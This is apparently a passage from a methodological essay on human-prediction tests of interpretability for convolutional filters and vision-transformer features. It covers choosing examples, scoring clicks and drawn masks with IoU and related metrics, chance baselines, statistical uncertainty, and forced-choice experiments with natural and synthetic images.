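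The examples should also cover the range of responses that count as active. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* describes a neuron that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. People who saw only its strongest responses would predict snow and miss the dogs. If the mask's threshold was low enough to include the dogs, these errors would come from the choice of examples and would be little evidence about whether the neuron is understandable. It also helps to include a few images that the filter did not respond to. For example, seeing a manhole cover with no response next to nine highlighted wheels lets people learn that being round is not enough to activate the filter.

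### Choosing the new images

The test image must be new to the participant, and it should not be nearly identical to an example, as the next frame of the same video would be. Otherwise people can answer from memory without understanding the filter.

It also helps if the image contains more than one plausible target. A photograph of a single bicycle on a white background is a poor test, because almost anyone would mark the bicycle. In a street scene with a bicycle, a round clock and a striped awning, people who think the filter responds to wheels, circles or stripes will mark different places.

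The test should include some images that the filter doesn't respond to, and participants need to be able to answer "nowhere". Suppose a filter responds only to wheels with spokes, but a participant believes it responds to all wheels. The participant may mark the right place on every image where the filter responds, so only an image with a solid wheel would show that their concept is too broad. The test needs near misses like this one because "nowhere" is an easy answer for a random photograph, such as a picture of a lake.

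People have had difficulty recognizing when a filter will not respond anywhere in an image. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 6 of the 20 test images had no response in any square of the grid, and only 7 of the 16 participants whose answers counted identified all or almost all of them. Those seven had also described the concepts in more detail than the others, which suggests that a vague idea of a concept leads people to see it where it is absent. The sample is small and covers only two features, one for tree branches and one for water.

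"Nowhere" can be a correct answer only if the threshold allows empty masks, which rules out a quantile computed separately for each image. The researcher should also report missed responses separately from marks on images where the filter doesn't respond, since someone who always answered "nowhere" would get all of those images right.

### Drawing, clicking or rating a grid

A drawing records the size of the predicted region and can include several separate places, such as both wheels of a bicycle, while a click records only one point. Someone who thinks the filter responds to hubcaps and someone who thinks it responds to whole wheels may click on the same spot, and that click would count as correct for either kind of filter. If asked to draw, they would mark regions of different sizes.

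But drawings also contain errors unrelated to understanding. Someone who traces a wheel draws a circle, while the filter's mask is built from a coarse grid and may be roughly square. A circle that just fits inside a square mask covers only 79 percent of it, even if the person has understood the filter perfectly. A click in the middle of the wheel would avoid this penalty, but clicks are a lenient measure, because a random click on a map where a quarter of the cells are active has a one in four chance of landing on an active cell.

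Clicking is much faster than the grid task, in which each person had to rate 320 squares to cover just two features. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a short conference version of the 2026 work, Colin, Oliver and Serre report that about 40 people per model covered 1,677 trials, or roughly 40 clicks each, in a session of 10 to 13 minutes.

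The grid's advantage over both other methods is that people can predict the strength of the response as well as its place, though it is unclear how well they can do this. One participant reported a clear difference between squares rated low and medium but could not tell medium from high. The correlation between people's ratings and the real activations averaged 0.51 for the branches feature and 0.63 for the water feature. Most participants had correctly named branches and water, so knowing the concept was not enough to predict the activations accurately. Drawing is a simpler task because people only mark each position as in or out.

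A computer can also mark the region. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses Grounded SAM 2, a model that outlines the things named in a text, to predict where a neuron will respond. An earlier attempt with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, failed because the model could not track the positions of the image patches. Using Grounded SAM 2 is cheap but works only for patterns that someone can put into words.

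I expect drawing to suit a study of a few filters, where the exact extent of the concept matters, and clicking to suit a survey of hundreds.

### Practice and attention checks

Predicting a filter's response is an unfamiliar task, and people who misunderstand the instructions will make the filter look incomprehensible. Practice trials reduce this risk. Gale and colleagues gave participants six practice trials, with panels of 20 images, before asking them to judge units in AlexNet. In a drawing test, practice could use invented filters with known answers, such as one that responds to anything red, and show people the correct mask after each attempt.

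Colin and colleagues warned participants that the visual element was not necessarily about the main object in the image. Without that warning, many people would probably mark the largest object each time.

Online participants sometimes click at random to finish quickly. Colin and colleagues kept only those who passed at least four of six practice trials, answered all four attention checks correctly, and finished within three standard deviations of the average time. Of about 440 people recruited, 377 met these conditions.

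A rule for excluding participants should not depend on how well they understood the filters being tested. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* started with 21 participants and removed those whose explanations of both features were missing or very unspecific, such as "I don't know". Some of them may have been careless, but an attentive person might also write "I don't know" about a feature that makes no sense. Excluding people for such answers can make features look more understandable than they are.

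### A clicking experiment on six vision transformers

The experiment by Colin and colleagues tested sparse-autoencoder features of vision transformers, not convolutional filters, so its scores do not show how well people can predict where filters will respond. The task would work for filters with few changes. A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and processes them together instead of sliding filters across the image. For each patch, the autoencoder represented the activations of the model's last layer with 38 active features out of 7,680, or out of 3,840 for the smallest model.

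To select features, Colin and colleagues took one image from each of 559 broad categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each model, they picked the three features that contributed most to classifying each image, leaving out features active on more than 10 percent of patches. This gave 1,677 trials per model and between 545 and 1,305 different features, because some features were picked for several images.

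Participants saw one computer-generated image and nine natural images that strongly activated the feature, with a heatmap for each natural image. They then clicked the spot on a new image where they thought the feature would appear. The selection favoured features that mattered for a given image, so the task had no equivalent of the silent images, and people could not answer "nowhere". It therefore tested only whether they could find a feature that was present.

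The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that repeatedly covers random parts of an image and records how the response changes. They only estimate which regions the response depends on. A test of convolutional filters could use the filters' activation maps instead.

To score a click, Colin and colleagues found the share p of the heatmap's pixels whose values were no higher than the value at the clicked point. They also found the same share for the heatmap's mean value, pμ. The score is:

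s = 0.5 × p / pμ, if p is below pμ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − pμ) / (1 − pμ), otherwise

Suppose the mean is higher than 70 percent of the pixels, so pμ = 0.7. A click at p = 0.94 scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.3 = 0.9. A click at p = 0.35 scores 0.5 × 0.35/0.7 = 0.25. A click on a pixel with the mean value always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues define as chance.

However, a person clicking at random would average 0.5 only when the heatmap's mean is also its median. A random click is equally likely to land at any value of p, so it falls below the mean with probability pμ. Clicks below the mean score 0.25 on average and the rest average 0.75, so the expected score is 0.25pμ + 0.75(1 − pμ) = 0.75 − 0.5pμ. For pμ = 0.7 this is 0.4. Random clicking therefore scores lower on heatmaps where a few bright pixels pull the mean up.

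People might also guess by always clicking on the main object in a photograph. Features that matter for classifying the photograph probably often lie on that object, so someone who did this and ignored the examples might score well above 0.5. Testing a group of people who hadn't seen any examples would show how much of the score comes from this habit.

### How well people found the features

The table gives the median scores. Supervised models learned from labelled images, the two DINO models from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text. Colin and colleagues call the last four models "foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that others adapt to many tasks. The second column of scores uses the same clicks but makes the heatmaps with HSIC instead of RISE.

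| Model | Training | Score with RISE | Score with HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | supervised | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| ViT-S | supervised | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 57.8 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 64.9 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than supervised models of the same size. ViT-S is smaller than the others, so ViT-B is the only supervised model in that comparison. With RISE, ViT-B leads the best foundation model by 6.3 points. With HSIC, the lead falls to 1.4 points, and ViT-S drops below both CLIP and DINOv3. SigLIP and DINOv2 score low with either method, but the general claim about foundation models looks less secure.

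The choice of heatmap affects the scores even though the two methods mostly agree about where a feature is strongest. When Colin and colleagues treated the peak of each HSIC heatmap as a click and scored it with RISE, the median score was between 89 and 95 for every model. Human clicks scored 6 to 14 points lower with HSIC than with RISE. A score of 86 therefore measures agreement with one particular proxy and doesn't mean that people are right 86 percent of the time.

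The features depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random starting point and looked for matching features. They found matches for 84 percent of features in DINOv2 but only about half of those in CLIP and DINOv3. Limiting the analysis to matched features changed no model's median by more than 3.3 points, so unstable features do not explain the results. Convolutional filters do not have this problem because they are part of the network.

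More accurate models did not have more predictable features. The correlation between the click score and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, which is not statistically significant. Colin and colleagues describe task performance and interpretability as largely unrelated, but six models are too few to show that. With six models, a correlation is significant at the 5 percent level only if its magnitude exceeds about 0.81, so the test could easily miss a fairly strong relationship.

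### Focal and diffuse features

The strongest predictor of a model's click score was how concentrated its features' heatmaps were. Colin and colleagues measured this with the Hoyer metric, where n is the number of pixels and x is the list of their values:

H = (√n − Σ|x| / √Σx²) / (√n − 1)

On a map with 16 pixels, the measure is (4 − 1)/3 = 1 for a single active pixel, (4 − 2)/3 = 0.67 for four equally active pixels, and 0 for 16 equally active pixels. Across the six models, its correlation with the click score was 0.91. The proposed explanation is that people can link a concentrated response to something specific, like an object part or a texture, but have to guess what the active regions have in common when the response is diffuse. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2.

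The scoring formula probably did not create this relationship, because it penalizes concentrated features. Their heatmaps tend to have a mean well above the median, and for any given p, a higher pμ lowers the score.

The heatmaps are a more serious concern, because the study used RISE heatmaps both to measure concentration and to score the clicks. If RISE worked badly for some features, their heatmaps could look diffuse and people's clicks could score poorly, even if the features were easy to understand. Scoring clicks with one method and measuring concentration with another would help rule this out. With convolutional filters, a researcher could use the activation maps for both purposes instead of RISE.

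The Hoyer metric also ignores position, so four active pixels score 0.67 whether they form a block or are in the four corners. As a rough check on grouping, Colin and colleagues measured how well the heatmaps compressed as image files, since grouped regions compress better than scattered ones. Models with more compressible heatmaps tended to have higher click scores, but the correlation, with a magnitude of 0.64, was not significant.

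They found one other strong correlation (0.84). Models had more predictable features when their measure of similarity more closely matched people's broad judgments, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass. They found no such correlation for judgments about fine visual differences. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that concentration and agreement on broad similarity may be correlated across these six models, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

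### Describing the features in words

Other participants saw the same kinds of examples but wrote a short description of the feature instead of clicking. Colin and colleagues call this task "semanticity" and the clicking task "localizability". For each model, they chose about 300 features, spread evenly from the hardest to the easiest to locate, and collected about 900 descriptions.

They scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. For plausibility, they cropped each of the nine example images around the heatmap's peak and used CLIP to measure how well the description matched the crops. For agreement, they used a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

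| Model | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All six models had fairly similar plausibility scores, above the average of 0.19 for descriptions paired with the wrong feature's images. Models with higher click scores also had higher plausibility (a correlation of 0.84) and agreement (0.82). This makes it less likely that the click results come only from the scoring formula, although participants in both tasks relied on RISE heatmaps to understand the features.

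CLIP was one of the tested models and was also used to score plausibility, which could have biased the scores towards its own features. Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with six other models that compare images and text. ViT-B still ranked above the four foundation models, and SigLIP still ranked last.

A more basic limit is that plausibility depends only on the feature's strongest images. "Dog" might fit all nine crops of a feature that responds only to dogs' ears. Asking people to click or draw where the feature will respond on a new image could reveal the difference between "dog" and "dogs' ears".

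People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest click score and the lowest agreement between descriptions. Asking participants whether they understand a filter therefore cannot replace having them predict its response.

### More filters or more trials

With a limited number of judgments, a researcher can test many filters a few times or a few filters many times. Suppose the test covers F filters with R trials each. If B is the variance between filters' true scores and W is the variance between trials on the same filter, the variance of the average score is:

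B / F + W / (F × R)

The total number of judgments, F × R, is fixed, so the second term does not change. The first term shrinks as F grows. One trial on each of many filters is therefore the best way to use those judgments to estimate a layer's average.

Colin and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a pilot with 80 neurons of DINOv2. They repeatedly drew smaller samples from the data and measured how much the average score varied. With 10, 30 and 60 neurons, the standard deviation was 0.029, 0.014 and 0.006. With all 80 neurons but only one trial on one image for each, it was 0.038. Using three trials on that image reduced it only to 0.028.

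The figure for 60 neurons is too low for a whole layer. A sample of 60 out of 80 contains three quarters of the neurons it is compared with, so its average can't differ much from theirs. The results for smaller samples suggest a standard deviation of about 0.10 between neurons. The average of 60 neurons drawn from a much larger layer would then have a standard deviation of about 0.013, roughly twice the reported figure.

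The same pilot suggests a standard deviation of about 0.34 between single judgments of one neuron. With 800 judgments, testing 800 filters once each instead of 80 filters ten times each would modestly reduce the standard error of the layer's average, from 0.0164 to about 0.0125.

One trial per filter is almost useless for deciding whether a particular filter encodes wheels. The standard error of that filter's score would be 0.34 with a single judgment and about 0.11 with ten. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 46 judgments of the same filter, preferably on many different images.

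## Scoring a drawn prediction against the filter's mask

A drawing and a filter's mask are both regions of the same image, so a researcher can score the drawing by how well the two overlap. Suppose a participant gets the photograph of the wheel without its activation map and marks the six cells in rows 2 and 3, columns 2 to 4:

```
activation map     drawing
0  0  1  0         .  .  .  .
0  6  8  1         .  x  x  x
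0  5  9  2         .  x  x  x
0  0  2  0         .  .  .  .
```

With a threshold of 7, the mask has two cells and the IoU is 2/6 = 0.33. With a threshold of half the maximum, it has four cells and the IoU is 4/6 = 0.67. With a threshold of zero, it has eight cells and the IoU is 6/8 = 0.75. If the pass mark were 0.5, the same drawing would fail at the strictest threshold and pass at the other two.

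### Which errors each score misses

Let h be the number of cells in both the drawing and the mask, e the extra cells that are only in the drawing, m the missed cells that are only in the mask, and n the cells in neither. The common scores are:

- IoU = h / (h + e + m)
- Dice = 2h / (2h + e + m)
- Precision = h / (h + e)
- Recall = h / (h + m)
- Pixel accuracy = (h + n) / (h + e + m + n)

The table applies them to the six-cell drawing. The last column gives the pixel accuracy of someone who marks nothing.

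| Threshold | Mask | IoU | Dice | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Accuracy, blank drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 cells | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 75% | 87.5% |
| 4.5 | 4 cells | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 87.5% | 75% |
| 0 | 8 cells | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 87.5% | 50% |

Pixel accuracy is the worst choice. Most masks are small, so most cells are outside both the mask and the drawing, and a person gets credit for leaving them blank. Against the two-cell mask, a blank drawing can score higher than one that contains the whole mask. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) lists this among 37 sources of misleading scores, collected from a panel of 62 specialists, mostly in medical imaging.

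Missed cells do not lower precision, so someone who marked only the cell with the 9 would have a precision of 1 at every threshold. Colouring in the whole image gives a recall of 1, because extra cells do not lower recall. Precision and recall together show whether a drawing is too large or too small, which IoU and Dice do not.

For any one image, Dice gives higher numbers than IoU but no extra information, because Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Researchers can easily overlook such relationships. Reinke and colleagues found that the organisers of three out of 138 image-analysis competitions had unknowingly ranked entries by two versions of the same metric. Another competition used the name "precision" for the IoU formula, and later studies copied this usage. It is safest to report IoU with precision and recall, and to print the formulas.

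All of these scores give large regions more weight. If a filter responds to the big front wheel of a truck and to three small wheels in the background, a person who marks only the big wheel can score higher than a person who marks only the three small ones. To find out whether people know that the filter responds to every wheel, a researcher also has to count how many separate regions each person found.

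### What people could score without understanding the filter

To interpret an IoU of 0.67, we need to know what someone with no knowledge of the filter would score. The simplest chance baseline is the average IoU of six cells picked at random. Of the 8,008 ways to pick six cells out of 16, C(4, k) × C(12, 6 − k) share k cells with the four-cell mask, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each of these picks has an IoU of k / (10 − k), because the six picked cells and the four mask cells together cover 10 − k distinct cells.

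| Shared cells (k) | Number of drawings | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 924 | 0 |
| 1 | 3,168 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 2,970 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 880 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 66 | 0.67 |

The average IoU across all 8,008 drawings, weighted by the number of drawings at each value, is 0.19. It is 0.11 for the two-cell mask and 0.28 for the eight-cell mask. The drawn prediction therefore beats the average for the corresponding mask by 0.48 at half the maximum and by 0.47 at a threshold of zero, so its higher raw score at zero does not indicate better understanding.

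This baseline is too easy to beat, because people draw connected shapes instead of scattered cells. A fairer version keeps the participant's shape and moves it around the image. A block two cells high and three wide fits in the grid in six positions. Two of them score 0.67 and the other four score 0.25, for an average of 0.39. A third of random placements do as well as the participant's drawing, so this one drawing is almost no evidence that the participant understood the filter.

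Some habits would score even better than random placement. Someone who always marked the four cells in the middle of the image would score a perfect 1 here, because the wheel is in the centre. Judges could plausibly have such habits. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, describe two well-established tendencies in how people look at pictures. Their eyes go to the centre even when the relevant content is elsewhere, and eye-catching things such as faces attract them regardless of the task. The baselines should therefore include a central blob of typical size and an outline of the most eye-catching object.

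Müller and colleagues also give a reason to measure baselines on the test's own images. They compared the areas that contributed to a network's classification with areas that people had looked at or selected by hand. For photographs of single objects, the hand-selected areas were the most similar to the network's. For landscapes, similarity was equally low however people had indicated the areas. Nobody had asked these people to predict which areas the network would use; they were judging what mattered for recognising the scene. Some overlap between a drawing and a mask can come from this kind of judgment alone, and how much probably depends on the type of picture.

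A stricter baseline scores each drawing against the masks of other filters in the layer, say 49 of them, on the same image. Many of these filters may respond to the same conspicuous object, so a drawing could fit all of their masks fairly well. If people have learned something specific to the wheel filter, their drawings should fit its mask better than nearly all the others. Any other wheel filters in the layer would also score well, so a few similar scores do not count against the result.

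*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* includes a related check on a language model that predicted activations from written descriptions of image patches. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.35 with the real activations, which fell to −0.01 when the researchers shuffled the descriptions among the patches. The equivalent control for people is to show a second group examples from the wrong filter and score their drawings as usual. In a similar control, Colin and colleagues replaced the informative examples in a two-choice task with nearly uninformative ones, and people still chose correctly 60 percent of the time for one network, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

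A drawn prediction should score higher than the highest of these baselines. A fixed cut-off can't replace them, because the same IoU may be easy to reach on one set of images and hard on another. The breast-screening system highlights neurons whose maps overlap a radiologist's drawing with an IoU above 0.2. That would be a poor pass mark for a test of understanding, because randomly scattered cells average almost that much in the wheel example. It does little harm in breast screening, because the chance score would be far lower for a small lesion on a detailed map and the radiologist goes on to inspect each neuron's top images.

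### How well people agree with each other

People who have the same concept in mind will still draw it differently, so a perfect score is an unrealistic target. The usual reference is the human ceiling, the average IoU between different people's drawings for the same filter and image. Reinke and colleagues likewise advise comparing any score with the variation between human annotators. They show that two annotators' outlines of the same small structure can have a low Dice score even when neither annotator has made a serious mistake.

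Suppose a second participant marks only the four middle cells of the wheel photograph, and a third marks those four and the two cells below them. The IoUs between the three pairs of drawings are 0.67, 0.67 and 0.50, which average 0.61. Against the four-cell mask, the three people score 0.67, 1 and 0.67, which average 0.78. On average, their drawings match the mask better than they match each other. This can happen when people make different small errors around the same correct region, so the human ceiling is a reference point rather than a strict limit.

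Averaging the drawings before scoring them would change the comparison. The cells that at least two of the three people marked are exactly the four in the mask, so the majority drawing scores 1. That score measures what the group knows collectively, so comparing it with the agreement between individuals would be misleading.

Reading the two kinds of agreement together says more than either alone. "High" here means well above the strongest baseline.

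| | High agreement with the filter | Low agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| **High agreement between people** | People share a concept that predicts the filter | People have found a concept that the filter does not encode |
| **Low agreement between people** | People have found different parts of what the filter responds to | People have no shared concept that predicts the filter |

When people agree with each other but not with the filter, they probably weren't careless, because careless people would rarely mark the same place. The examples have given them a clear but wrong idea of what the filter detects. If every example showed wheels on wet roads, everyone might mark the wheels of a parked bicycle while the filter responded to a puddle. Before drawing this conclusion, the researcher should check precision and recall. If everyone draws the whole wheel and the mask covers only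 the hubcap, IoU will be low but recall will be close to 1, because people marked the right place but too large an area.

The opposite case, high agreement with the filter but low agreement between people, is possible only within limits. One minus the IoU behaves like a distance, so two drawings that are both close to the mask must be fairly close to each other. If two people each score 0.8 against the mask, their IoU with each other is at least 0.6. If they each score 0.5, their drawings may not overlap at all. For example, each person could mark a different wheel of a bicycle when the mask covers both wheels. A polysemantic filter that responded to both snow and dogs in one photograph could produce the same pattern if some people had noticed only the snow and others only the dogs.

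Low agreement on both counts is the hardest result to interpret. The filter may respond to something people can't recognise, but poor examples or confusing instructions would produce the same result. People's scores on the invented practice filters can show whether the procedure works.

### Coarse maps and misaligned edges

A small position error lowers IoU more when the mask is small. In a layer where each cell stands for 32 by 32 pixels, a square mask two cells wide is 64 pixels wide. A drawing of the same size and shape, shifted 16 pixels to the left, has an IoU of 48/80 = 0.60. With a mask six cells wide, the same shift gives 176/208 = 0.85. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) concludes that IoU and Dice are generally unsuitable for very small structures, and shows that an average over all sizes can hide low scores on small ones. It therefore helps to report results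 separately for small and large masks.

A drawing that is too small also gets a lower IoU than one that is too large by the same margin. For a mask four cells wide and four high, a drawing one cell too small on every side has an IoU of 4/16 = 0.25, while one that is one cell too large on every side has an IoU of 16/36 = 0.44. Participants who learned this could raise their scores by erring on the large side.

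One remedy is to convert the drawing to the filter's own grid by keeping each cell that the drawing covers at least half of. A circle that just fits inside a two-by-two block then becomes the full block, so the participant isn't penalized for drawing a round wheel. The mask should come directly from the coarse map. *Net2Vec* thresholds the map before enlarging it, so the mask's edges follow the cell borders. A small error can still lower the score considerably. If the mask has two cells, a drawing that covers both plus one extra cell has an IoU of only 0.67.

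Another remedy is to compare the outlines and ignore any gap smaller than a set tolerance. Reinke and colleagues show that this can allow for ordinary differences between annotators, but in one of their examples, a prediction with a hole in the middle got a perfect outline score. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), the companion to their catalogue of errors, recommends adding an outline score to an overlap score for small structures with uncertain edges. For drawn predictions, a sensible tolerance would be about half a cell, because the activation map contains no finer information about position.

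### Images on which the filter does not respond

If the mask and the drawing are both empty, the IoU is 0/0, which is undefined. If only the mask is empty, the IoU is zero however much the person marked. Precision is undefined when the drawing is empty, and recall is undefined when the mask is empty.

When the filter doesn't respond to an image and the person correctly marks nothing, IoU is 0/0. Counting this as a perfect score can reward someone who knows nothing about the filter. Suppose a test has six images with a response and four without. Someone who leaves every image blank scores 1 on the four images without a response and 0 on the rest, an average of 0.40. Someone who averages 0.60 on the six images with a response but puts a small mark on each of the other four gets only 0.36 overall. Averaging IoU over only the images with a response, and reporting the others separately, avoids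 this problem.

Dropping cases without a value is also risky if nobody reports how many there were. In one comparison in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a language model predicted the activations of up to 200 neurons in each of several layers. The correlation had no value when the predicted and real activations were all zero, and the researchers left those neurons out. This removed 181 neurons from the earliest layer, so its average of 0.30, the highest for any layer's neurons in that comparison, came from at most 19 neurons. The researchers reported the exclusions. They also note that a model that always predicted zero would pass these cases, and they checked that the language model's other predictions varied.

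### Scores that need no threshold

A researcher can avoid choosing a threshold by comparing the drawing with the activation map itself, for example by writing the drawing as ones and zeros and calculating its correlation with the activations. The six-cell drawing has a correlation of 0.79 with the wheel map. A drawing of the four middle cells scores 0.94, and a drawing of the two cells with the values 8 and 9 scores 0.80. Random drawings average zero, so these scores are easier to interpret than IoU. But a judge who always marks the centre would still score 0.94, so a threshold-free score should be compared with the same strong baselines.

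Another option is the probability that a randomly chosen marked cell has a higher activation than a randomly chosen unmarked one, counting ties as half. This equals the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure for classifiers. The six-cell drawing has 6 × 10 = 60 such pairs, and the marked cells score 58 points, which gives 0.97. Guessing would give 0.5. The weakness of this measure is that it hardly depends on the drawing's size. The two-cell and four-cell drawings both score a perfect 1, although one marks a hubcap and the other a wheel.

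With several participants, the share of people who marked each cell also gives a graded prediction. For the three participants above, the individual correlations average 0.82, while the map of these shares has a correlation of 0.94. The combined map scores higher because individual errors cancel out, as they do in the majority drawing.

### Averaging over people, filters and images

There are several ways to combine the scores from many images into one number. *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (2020), which scores computed masks instead of drawings, reports both the average IoU and the share of images whose IoU reaches a fixed level. Two sets of scores can have the same average but very different shares. If people score 0.66, 0.66 and 0 on three images, the average is 0.44 and two thirds of the images reach 0.5. If they score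 0.44 on all three, the average is also 0.44, but no image reaches 0.5. The first pattern suggests a concept that works for most images but fails completely on one, and that failure is worth investigating.

The uncertainty of the average has several sources. Some people are better at the task, some filters are easier, and some images are easier for a given filter. If P people all judge the same F filters, with I different images for each filter, the variance of the average score is approximately:

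V(people) / P + V(filters) / F + V(images) / (F × I) + V(rest) / (P × F × I)

Suppose the standard deviations are 0.10 between people, 0.10 between filters, 0.15 between images and 0.20 for everything else. With 20 people, 50 filters and four images per filter, there are 4,000 drawings and the standard error is about 0.029. Treating the drawings as independent would give about 0.0045, which is more than six times too small. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 20 people, and showing them more images would barely reduce it.

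Reinke and colleagues describe the same mistake in medicine, where one patient with many scans can dominate an average. A common solution is a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and measures how much the result varies. It has to resample people and filters with all their drawings, because resampling individual drawings would repeat the mistake.

Researchers don't always explain how they handle repeated clicks from the same person or on the same feature. Colin and colleagues compared six models' click scores with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which assumes independent scores, and found a difference (p < 0.001). But each person made many clicks, and some features appeared in several trials, so the test overstated the evidence if it treated each click as a separate case. The difference was large enough that it would probably remain in a stricter analysis, but smaller gaps between individual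 models might not.

Cells within an image are not independent either. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* reports a correlation of 0.76 between one feature's predicted and real activations over 160 patches, with a p-value of about 10⁻³¹. Those patches came from ten images, and neighbouring patches often show the same leaf or stretch of water, so the evidence is much weaker than such a p-value would normally indicate.

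In the study, participants' average correlations had a standard deviation of 0.15 for the branches feature and 0.31 for the water feature. With 16 participants, the standard errors are about 0.04 and 0.08, which are small enough to show that people did better than chance on both features. But two features are too few to estimate how predictable the rest are.

### A decision rule fixed in advance

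The threshold, the score, the baselines and the way of averaging all affect the result, and a researcher who chose them after seeing the drawings could make many filters pass or fail. The choices should therefore be in writing before the first participant starts. A reasonable rule might count a filter as predictable if it meets three conditions:

1. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average IoU lies entirely above the strongest baseline.
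2. The average covers at least half the distance from that baseline to the human ceiling.
3. People mark something on no more than a fifth of the silent images.

With a baseline of 0.39 and a ceiling of 0.61, the second condition requires an average of at least 0.50. The half and the fifth are judgment calls. If the baseline is close to the ceiling, the researcher can't use the images to tell people who understand the filter from people who don't, and needs different images.

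A test with a 5 percent false-positive rate would pass about 26 of a layer's 512 filters even if people understood none of them, so the rule needs a correction for the number of filters tested.

The scoring also needs an "undecided" category. If drawings vary as much as the single judgments in the pilot by Colin and colleagues, a filter's average over ten drawings has a margin of error of about ±0.2. Many filters would then have intervals that include both the baseline and the ceiling, and counting them as failures would make the layer look less understandable than the data justify.

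## Asking people which of two images activates a filter more

In a forced-choice task, a person looks at two new images and picks the one that activates the filter more. This is easier to score than a drawing test, which needs a threshold, an overlap score and several baselines. Each answer is right or wrong, and someone who guesses will be right 50 percent of the time on average. The largest experiments on how well people can predict how convolutional filters respond have used this task.

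The screen usually shows nine reference images on the right that activate the filter strongly, nine on the left that activate it least, and two new photographs in the middle. These two are the query images, one from the top of the filter's activation range and one from the bottom. The person, who doesn't need to know what a filter is, clicks on the query image that fits the right-hand group, choosing 1, 2 or 3 to show how confident they are.

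The lowest activations can be strongly negative, because experimenters often record them before the network replaces negative sums with zero. The left-hand group can therefore have its own clear theme. For the edge filter described earlier, it would show edges from bright to dark, the pattern that suppresses the filter.

Each image gets a single number, the average of the filter's activation map. The 16 cells in the wheel photograph's map add up to 34, an average of 2.1. A photograph with a faint texture that gave 3 in every cell would rank higher, although 3 is far below the 9 on the wheel. The pattern is therefore likely to fill much of the frame in a filter's highest-ranked images. A correct choice also doesn't show that a person knows which part of the image the filter responded to.

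### Photographs and synthetic images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task to test feature visualization, a popular way of explaining filters. A computer starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the filter's activation, producing a synthetic image that often activates the filter far more than any photograph does. Supporters hoped that such images would isolate the pattern a filter responds to. A photograph that activates a feather filter usually also shows a beak, claws and sky, whereas the synthetic image should contain only feathers.

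Borowski and colleagues ran two experiments on GoogLeNet, with 10 and 23 participants. They included natural photographs as a simple baseline and expected the synthetic images to do better. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Reference images | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 82 | 92 |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 72 | 91 |
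| One strong, second experiment | 64 | 73 |

Photographs helped more than synthetic images in every row, and in the first experiment people answered about 3.7 seconds faster with them. Without reference images, people scored close to 50 percent. The score for synthetic images fell by ten points between the experiments, more than the margins of about ±4 points would explain, so the exact figure probably depends on details of the design and on the participants.

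Familiarity with neural networks made no significant difference. Filters that earlier researchers had singled out as easy to understand scored only slightly higher than randomly chosen ones. This only weakly addresses the worry about testing just the clearest filters, because accuracy was already above 90 percent and clearer filters had little room to score higher.

Borowski and colleagues also looked at individual filters. The easy ones seemed to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects. For the difficult ones, the reference images were varied and had no obvious theme. People still often chose correctly, and the researchers could not explain how. Three participants said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions.

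### Covering part of an image

A year later, part of the same group tested whether synthetic images help people understand what causes a filter to respond (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*). Someone who knows the cause should be able to predict the effect of covering it. The researchers took photographs that strongly activated a filter and covered part of each with a 90 by 90 pixel square, about a sixth of an image 224 pixels wide. They made one version with the square where it lowered the activation most and another with the square where it lowered the activation least. Participants saw both versions and chose the one they thought activated the filter more.

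Five groups of 50 online participants each saw a different kind of reference image:

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic | 68% |
| Natural, mixed or blurred | 66–67% |

The mixed set contained five photographs and four synthetic images. The blurred set contained photographs that were sharp only in the patch that mattered most.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, defines the utility of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. For synthetic images, the utility is about 32 points in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues but only 8 points here.

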